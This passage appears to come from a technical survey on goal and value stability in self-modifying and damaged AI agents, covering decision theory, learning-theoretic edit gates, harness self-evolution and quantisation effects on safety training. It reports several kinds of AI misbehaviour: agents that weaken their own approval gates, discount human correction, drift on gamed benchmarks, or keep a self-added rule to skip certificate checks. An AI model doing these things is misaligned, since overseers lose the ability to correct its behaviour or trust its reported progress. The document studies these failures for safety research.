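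Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An ordinary agent refuses to pay once it sees heads, so if it expected the game, it would want to modify itself beforehand into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays, because the commitment is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average, so it has no need to modify itself.

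Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. They find the result unsatisfying because an agent that makes a single decision has no later self to trust. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and its successive selves can fail to coordinate.

In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice and presses again. It earns $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other self will press green with probability q, the expected payoff is 10q dollars for green and 5(1 − q) dollars for red, so it presses red whenever q is below one third. Both selves can have the same goal and still earn $5 instead of $10.

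Demski and colleagues first assume that such problems do not arise. They then prove a stronger theorem in which the agent does not know which actions it will take later, only that it will choose them by its usual rule. They assume that each self-modification changes only one response and does not trigger further modifications. They also assume that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. They describe the results as mathematical sketches.

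The theorems cover an agent that does not want to change itself, so they do not rule out changes caused by damage. Demski and colleagues assume that the hardware runs the software faithfully and otherwise leave it out. Their fairness assumption also fails on some machines. If a slow method of thinking drains a robot's battery, two programs that would behave identically on mains power differ in value, and the robot has a reason to replace one with the other. The phrase "does not strictly prefer" also allows indifference. Holtman's simulated factory was indifferent to some edits of its goal that would have mattered once production changed.

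Later work continues in this direction. *Seeking Collaborators* describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. Demski's working notes, *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), start from the idea that letting instances of an agent communicate could improve the theorems. His MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, outlines a project on when one logical inductor should trust another. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements whose truth it has not yet computed and improves those probabilities as it computes more, so it is closer to a real machine than an agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

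### Testing a successor

Engineers usually test new software and seldom prove much about it, but testing also has a limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. For any proposed check, they construct a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if it passes and well if it fails, so either verdict is wrong. The same limit applies to randomized checks that err at most a third of the time.

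A designer can avoid the contradiction by limiting how long each test runs and how many candidates it compares. A finite search then reliably finds a candidate that improves the test score, if there is one. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score.

Something similar could happen to a recovering robot without any self-reference. Suppose the robot walks 10 metres a minute and overheats after 480 minutes, so it covers 4,800 metres. Each update makes it 5% faster but cuts the time before it overheats by 10%. It passes a ten-minute speed test after each update. After five updates, it walks 12.8 metres a minute but overheats after 283 minutes, so it covers only about 3,600 metres.

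### Damage to memory

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite an agent's memory but not its code. At each step, the environment gives the agent a complete but possibly false history of its actions and observations. The agent can prove some histories false because they contain actions its policy would not have chosen.

The environment can get past this test. It lets the history grow by ten steps, deletes the last five, changes the latest remaining observation and continues. Every action in the history still matches the policy, because the agent did choose it. The environment can repeat this forever, and the agent loses half its experience without being able to tell.

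A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. But Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could still give unlimited false memories to agents that seek reward or correct predictions, because in some environments their behaviour becomes predictable enough to forge. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent, which is harder to predict, could be fooled only a finite number of times.

The test also depends on the agent still having the policy that produced its memories. If a robot overwrote its gait after losing a leg, its genuine memories from before the injury would no longer match what it would do now, and it might reject them as forgeries. Orseau and Ring raise the same problem for agents whose code the environment can modify.

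Memory loss can also make it useful to act at random. In one of their environments, the agent receives the same memory each time it fails, and it earns a reward only by doing something different from what it did at the second step. A deterministic agent does the same thing whenever its memory is the same, so it never earns the reward. With two actions to choose from, an agent that flips a coin succeeds half the time. A robot could face this problem if its leg is stuck and each failed attempt to free the leg restarts its computer from the same saved state.

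### Damage to the goal and the code that reads it

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* goes further and lets the environment run the agent. The agent is a region of the world whose contents at time t are πₜ, and the laws of the environment, ρ, determine how those contents change. The value of a history is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where the sum runs over the possible next contents, u is the utility function and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The formula contains no separate term for the agent's choices. The only free choice is the initial program π₁, which the designers pick subject to a limit on its length.

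The utility function need not be stored anywhere in the agent. Orseau and Ring imagine a world of cells on a grid, in which utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy it. The best initial program is the one that keeps the heart intact for longest, whether or not it contains a description of that goal. If it contains no such description, there may be no answer to whether the stored goal survived damage, though the designers can still ask how well the agent serves the goal they had in mind. The boundary between the agent and its surroundings may also become unclear as they change each other.

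No design can protect an agent in every environment of this kind. For any agent whose code the environment can read, there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and every other agent the maximum. Designers therefore have to decide which kinds of damage to prepare for.

Redundancy works well against small independent faults. If each of three copies of a goal has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, a majority vote goes wrong only when at least two copies are corrupted. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%. The calculation does not cover a power surge that hits all three copies or a fault in the code that counts the votes.

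Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that self-modification always requires some part that stays fixed while the rest changes. Perrier represents an update, U, and the apparatus that tells the system's states apart, D, as mathematical operations, and writes [U, D] = UD − DU. This is zero if the order of the two operations makes no difference. If a self-description R is built from D and parts that the update leaves alone, then

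[U, R] = Σⱼ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

for some operations Aⱼ and Bⱼ. If an update disturbs the apparatus, it therefore disturbs the self-description as well, unless the terms happen to cancel. A robot that checks its goal against a stored fingerprint illustrates the practical point. The check catches a change to the goal alone, but an update that rewrites both the goal and the fingerprint passes it.

### What carries over to a robot with a protected controller

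An engineer could object that no robot is an AIXI, seeks a proof before every step or operates in an environment that falsifies its memories. Demski and Garrabrant answer with an exchange in which a programmer complains that nobody could run a theorist's model, and the theorist replies that it is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an idealised model can become too unlike the real thing, and they make this complaint about AIXI themselves.

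This reply works better for some of the results than for others. The failure of realizability carries over almost unchanged, because every robot's self-model leaves something out, and the brake example needed only one missing variable. The failure of joint AIXI carries over least, because it requires an uncomputable sequence of actions. False memories fall in between. Accidental damage is unlikely to produce a long, perfectly consistent false history, but a robot can lose recent data and restart from an old saved state without any adversary.

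Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic from proving that everything it proves is true. It still allows many proofs about software. Engineers can prove that a particular controller keeps a modeled cart away from a wall, because the proof doesn't require the controller to certify its own reasoning. The theorem would become a practical obstacle for a machine that designs its own successors and accepts one only after proving that the successor's reasoning is sound in general. Few robots that relearn a gait do this.

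A designer can therefore restore much of control theory's assumption by storing the goal, the limits and the code that checks them in memory that the learning software cannot write to, and giving them a separate processor and power supply. The learner can then rewrite its self-model repeatedly without altering them. This resembles what Perrier describes as fixing part of the system by fiat, and it works against any damage confined to the learner's side.

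The protected part can also test the learner, for instance by running the aircraft's learning code on a simulated elevator of known strength, with a varied command, and checking whether the gains approach the right values. If the sign of the learning rate has flipped, the test will fail, and the protected part can load a clean copy. Detecting corruption in the protected part would require another checker, which could also fail. At some point designers have to stop adding checkers and rely on hardware failure rates measured on other machines before this one was damaged.

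## What changes of architecture do to learning systems

Protecting a stored goal does little good if the learning software around it can no longer learn. An agent that rewrites this software may have a good reason for every edit and still lose the ability to generalise from its data. It will then be unable to recover from the next change to its body. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, worked out when this can happen. They divide a learning agent into five parts that it might edit:

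| Part | Example of an edit | How the edit affects learning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Taking smaller learning steps | Changes how the agent searches among the rules it can represent |
| Representation | Adding a variable for a braking delay | Changes which rules it can represent |
| Architecture | Adding a memory module or a planner | Matters through the rules it makes available |
| Substrate | Moving to a different computer | Matters only if the agent can then compute or represent different things |
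| Edit-approval rule | Requiring a test before each edit | Limits which other edits the agent can reach |

"Substrate" here means only the kind of computer and its memory. A broken leg or a new camera belongs to none of the five parts, and would affect the learner by changing its data.

### Capacity and the learning guarantee

An agent that can represent more rules can fit more data, including data with no pattern. The *VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, measures this capacity. It is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way.

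Suppose a robot uses the slope of the ground, x, on a scale from −1 to 1, to judge whether a step is safe. It calls the step safe when the polynomial w₀ + w₁x + … + w_d xᵈ is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once. It can label two different slopes in all four possible ways, but it cannot label three increasing slopes "safe, unsafe, safe", so its VC dimension is 2. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so its VC dimension is d + 1.

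Wang and colleagues use polynomials like these as an example. In each round, their learner picks an update rule from a fixed set, which affects only how it finds the weights. It then raises the degree by one if that increases its utility on the evidence it has. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten recorded steps, even random ones, so a perfect fit gives no evidence about how well it will predict the eleventh.

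The guarantee at stake is *PAC learnability*, short for "probably approximately correct". A class of rules has it if, for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, some number of examples is always enough. With that many examples, a learner gets within ε of the best rule in the class with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the examples come from. Let G contain every rule in every class that the agent can reach by its own edits. The main theorem is that the guarantee survives if and only if

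VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

The number of examples needed then grows roughly as (K + log(1/δ))/ε². If the designer caps the robot's polynomials at degree 5, K is 6. If the degree has no limit, no number of examples is enough in the worst case.

The bound on capacity has to cover all the reachable rules together. Suppose each edit replaces the agent's hypothesis class with one that contains a single polynomial. A single polynomial can label each point in only one way, so each class has a VC dimension of 0. But the agent now learns by choosing edits, and the polynomials it can choose from together have unlimited capacity.

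The theorem identifies when an agent loses its learning guarantee, but it does not show that agents will reach that point. To prove that an agent can edit itself into an unlearnable state, Wang and colleagues give it a utility function that directly rewards capacity. They also acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case bounds predict, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well.

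### The two-gate rule

To keep an agent inside the bound, Wang and colleagues propose that every edit should pass two gates. The capacity gate requires all the rules in the edited class to belong to a fixed family with a VC dimension of at most K(m), a limit that depends on the number of training examples m. The validation gate tests the new rule on separate data and requires

new error ≤ old error − (2ε_V + τ).

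Here ε_V bounds the gap between validation error and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is the improvement the designer requires.

Suppose ε_V is 0.03, τ is 0.01 and the current rule gets 30% of the validation examples wrong. A new rule passes only if it gets at most 23% wrong. If each rule's validation error is within ε_V of its true error, the old rule's true error is at least 27% and the new one's is at most 26%, so each edit lowers the true error by at least one percentage point. If the true error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, the agent can make at most 20 edits. A larger family increases ε_V, so it needs more validation data. The designer must also fix the family and the thresholds before looking at those data.

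Damage causes problems at both gates. The theorem assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution, so after its body changes, the robot needs new validation data for its test to be valid. The capacity gate may also be too strict. If the cart with damaged brakes needs a variable for braking delay and no rule in the fixed family has one, the gate rejects an edit that adds one. The guarantee still holds, but it ensures only that the cart will end up close to the best of several wrong self-models.

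### Moving to a different computer

Two of Wang and colleagues' results are about a change of substrate. The first is that if two general-purpose computers can simulate each other, any problem learnable on one is learnable on the other with the same number of examples, up to a constant factor. The proof works by simulating the old learner on the new machine, where it produces the same rule from the same data.

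The new machine may be slower, and the theorem does not cover speed. A robot that needed 1,000 examples to relearn its gait still needs about 1,000. If it takes four times as long to process each example, it may fall over before it finishes relearning.

The second result is that moving to a fixed, finite memory can destroy learnability. The proof uses thresholds on the whole numbers, which are rules that answer "yes" when x is at least k. This is a simple class, with a VC dimension of only 1. Suppose a robot has to learn the load k, in kilograms, at which its damaged leg gives way, and has three bits of memory for what it learns. Three bits have eight states, so the robot can learn at most eight different rules. If k could be any whole number from 1 to 20, at least two thresholds must lead to the same state. If those are 12 and 15, the robot gives the same answer about a load of 13 kg in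 both cases, and it is wrong in one of them, however many examples it has seen.

This result matters in practice when damage or a transfer leaves the learner with much less memory than its task requires. Strictly, it applies to every real computer, because they all have finite memory, but even a kilobyte has far more states than a robot needs to store a threshold.

Both results depend on Wang and colleagues' assumption that a change of substrate affects how programs run but not which utilities the agent can express. Part of the question about goal stability is whether this assumption holds. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver equal numbers of parcels to two doors. To evaluate this goal, it has to track the difference between two counts, and with three bits of memory it can distinguish only eight differences. It cannot compute its utility beyond those eight, so the loss of memory that stops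 it learning a threshold also stops it representing its goal.

Even where the assumption holds, the theorems are about learnability, and an agent can learn well whatever its goal is. The cart that stored its goal as 15.9 wheel turns could meet all the theorems' conditions and still stop at 8.0 m.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) applies the argument to human correction, which brings it closer to goals. Suppose people tell a robot on ten occasions to stay out of the kitchen while someone is cooking. A learner with limited capacity has to find a general rule that fits all ten, while one with too much capacity can store ten exceptions and otherwise carry on as before. An agent could also edit its update rule so that correction counts for progressively less while the weight on task reward stays the same. It would look competent and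 keep improving at its task. The paper supports this hypothesis with a small synthetic study and does not claim to have observed it in deployed systems. Its list of editable parts includes the interface that supplies reward, which the earlier framework left out.

### An agent that can edit its own gate

The two-gate guarantee holds only while both gates remain intact. An agent that can edit its approval rule has a reason to weaken the gates if its utility would rise faster without them. A third gate could check edits to the first two, but the agent might then edit that one.

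Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates impossible to edit, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit to the approval rule to preserve the limit on capacity. They do not claim to have solved the regress. Designers can already implement the first two options with protected memory and a separate processor. The third requires a gate to approve its own successor, so a gate that relied on proof would be limited by Löb's theorem.

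### Agents built around a frozen language model

Many AI agents now cannot edit their language model, but they rewrite their *harness*, meaning the prompts, code, tools and procedures around the model. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines when such an agent should adopt an edit, given that a fix for failed tasks may cause failures on tasks that used to succeed.

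Let Z be the share of tasks on which the agent now fails, and let L be what better results on those tasks add to its average reward. Let δ be a limit on the average change in reward, up or down, on the tasks that it used to complete. The overall gain is then at least

L − (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose the agent fails on 20% of tasks and an edit would let it complete a quarter of those, so L is 0.05. If δ is 0.04, the loss on the other tasks is at most 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, which is less than L, so the edit is worth adopting. If δ is 0.10, the loss could be as high as 0.08, and the edit might do more harm than good.

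Cai and colleagues estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks and accept an edit only if the gain stays positive after they allow for sampling error. They also call this rule "Two-Gate", although it has no limit on capacity. With high probability, the guaranteed gains add up over successive edits, as long as the tasks and the reward stay the same.

The rule also cannot approve edits once an agent's average reward is high enough. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so an agent with an average close to 1 has little left to gain, and the rule counts all the permitted change on other tasks as a possible loss. With Z at 0.1, δ at 0.04 and a total estimation error of 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.036 − 0.05 = 0.914. Cai and colleagues offer another rule that goes further by measuring each edit's actual losses.

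Checking average performance protects an objective better than it protects a constraint. With δ at 0.04, an edit could still pass after turning complete success into complete failure on 4% of the tasks that used to work, and those might be the tasks in which a safety rule mattered.

The task reward is fixed throughout this theory, as it was in the experiments with damaged robots, but it is not fixed in every system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a robot's skills from the process that improves them, and points out that a robot that revises its own reward code can change the objective of its later learning.

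### Rising scores and falling performance

An agent can also drift away from its objective when nobody edits the reward. The chain of updates that Moser and colleagues constructed needs only a benchmark with a time limit. Take ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly to score. Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another:

| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Benchmark score | True score |
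|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues' two gates would not stop this if the validation error came from the time-limited score. Each update lowers that error by about 10 percentage points, more than the 7 required in the earlier example. The updates also pass the capacity gate, because six programs have a VC dimension of at most 2. An agent's desire to preserve its goal would not stop the updates either, since none of them changes the goal.

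Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. It is an open question how fast an agent could drift if it adapted to the test schedule.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence from real systems, including a case in which the scores used to accept updates rose while an external measure of correctness fell. It also describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on an agent that rewrites both its working methods and the way it improves them. Some of the agent's practice tasks used websites with self-signed certificates, which fail the standard check that a program is talking to the right site. The agent added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after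 further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. According to Pu and colleagues, researchers who test revised improvement methods measure capability gains more directly than whether constraints survive.

### One model in several harnesses

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how the values expressed in a model's behaviour change with the software around it. The benchmark has 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks. Each task sets two values against each other without naming them. The values come from 28 psychological inventories with 332 dimensions in all. Psychologists checked every task and its two example solutions, one favouring each value. A language model scores the agent's actions from 0 to 10, using a list of observable behaviours specific to the task.

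Using two of the inventories, the team first gave four models the same dilemmas as multiple-choice questions in chat and as tasks to carry out. The same model showed markedly different priorities in the two formats.

They then ran three models in four harnesses: a basic one called ReAct, and the widely used Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Some of the shifts were large, and one harness could push two models in opposite directions:

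| Model | Value | Score in ReAct | Score in another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Discomfort with ambiguity | 4.08 | 8.48 (Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed-mindedness | 5.96 | 3.29 (Codex) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Closed-mindedness | 4.18 | 7.67 (Codex) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Preference for predictability | 8.13 | 4.63 (OpenClaw) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Preference for predictability | 7.36 | 8.13 (OpenClaw) |

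In 74% of the 93 combinations of model and value, the highest- and lowest-scoring harnesses differed by more than 1 point, and in 26% they differed by more than 2. Dong and colleagues consider this comparable to the difference between model families, where the spread was 0.33 to 1.25 points. But that spread is between averages over a whole inventory, which hide differences on single values. In the basic harness, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 on respect for authority and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 2.09. An operator who kept the harness and replaced the model could therefore cause a bigger shift than any in the table. Changing models within one product line can also matter, since GPT-5.4 scored 7.1 on concern for the environment and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 4.4.

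Some of the extreme figures may be noise. Each value appears in about 26 tasks on average, and some evidently appear in far fewer. On "expressive suppression", ten of the fourteen models scored exactly 10.0 and the other four scored 2.0, 2.0, 6.0 and 8.0.

The results also don't show what changed inside the agent. A new harness gives a model different tools and feedback. If the model then acts less cautiously, it may rank outcomes differently, or it may expect its actions to have different effects. As with the two worn carts, these explanations can be distinguished only after the agent's self-model is corrected, and Dong and colleagues' models had no such correction. Their weights stayed frozen, so they could adjust to the new harness only within a single task.

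### Values after compression

Operators often compress a model to fit it on cheaper hardware. *Quantisation* does this by storing the model's numbers in fewer bits. Between −1 and 1, six bits give 64 levels about 0.03 apart, while three bits give 8 levels about 0.29 apart. This is a parametric change because the model's structure stays the same. Researchers have measured its effect on trained behaviour.

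*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that models quantised to three bits gave biased answers to between 6% and 21% of the test items they had previously answered without bias. Standard quality measures did not reveal the change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a larger comparison by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased across 50 quantised models and 13 tests of bias. Responses the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch.

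That pattern suggests that much of the change comes from rounding errors in decisions that were already close to a boundary. If a model refuses a request whenever some internal score is above zero, an error of 0.3 can reverse the decision when the score is 0.2 but not when it is 2.0. Compression is therefore most likely to break constraints that held only narrowly before it.

Other changes have more abrupt effects. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compresses a model's working memory of the text so far without changing its weights. In tests of eleven models with 1,894 prompts, safety training collapsed suddenly at a certain precision, which ranged from six bits for a Qwen model to two bits for a Gemma model. The collapse could not be foreseen from perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The paper attributes the difference between models to whether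 the parts of the memory that matter for safety coincide with the unusually large values that dominate the rounding. A designer therefore cannot assume that a setting that is safe for one model is safe for another.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites further cases in which some vulnerabilities stayed dormant at full precision and appeared only after quantisation to four bits, and models recovered up to 83% of sensitive information that earlier training had removed. According to the paper, this happens because quantisation methods are designed to reproduce the original model's numbers as closely as possible, and this target does not measure whether behaviour gets worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) makes the same point in its title. For agents, *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) reports that lightly compressed models passed every quality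 check that needs no test data, yet invented steps when they carried out procedures.

There is less evidence about distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), a study of models trained to reason more briefly, conjectures that distillation partly overwrites safety training because both are stored in the same weights. It also suggests that shorter reasoning may give a model less room to reconsider a harmful answer. The paper leaves testing both ideas to future work.

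### Changed without relearning

Quantisation and pruning change a finished model without teaching it anything about its new form. Measuring such a model is therefore like testing a robot that has just lost a leg and has not yet tried to walk. The measurements show that a change of substrate can directly weaken a constraint, but not what relearning would do to the constraint afterwards. In the proposed repairs, such as a short round of safety training after quantisation, people teach the model the constraint again.

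In *AdaRSI*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that comes closer to relearning. A language-model agent gives instructions to a separate network that moves a robot. If a step keeps failing, the agent tries other instructions, starting positions and approaches to find out whether the fault lies in its instructions or in the network's abilities. If the fault lies in the network's abilities, the agent collects demonstrations and trains a specialist copy of the network. In simulated tasks where the robot's actions took effect late, this retraining raised the success rate from 16.2% to 40.6%.

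This is a rough form of re-identification, because the agent learns from its failures what its own machinery can do. But the benchmark fixed what counted as success, so this experiment, like the damage-recovery ones, could not show whether the agent's goals drifted. To detect drift, researchers would have to test an agent's values before the change, immediately after it, and again once the agent had relearned.
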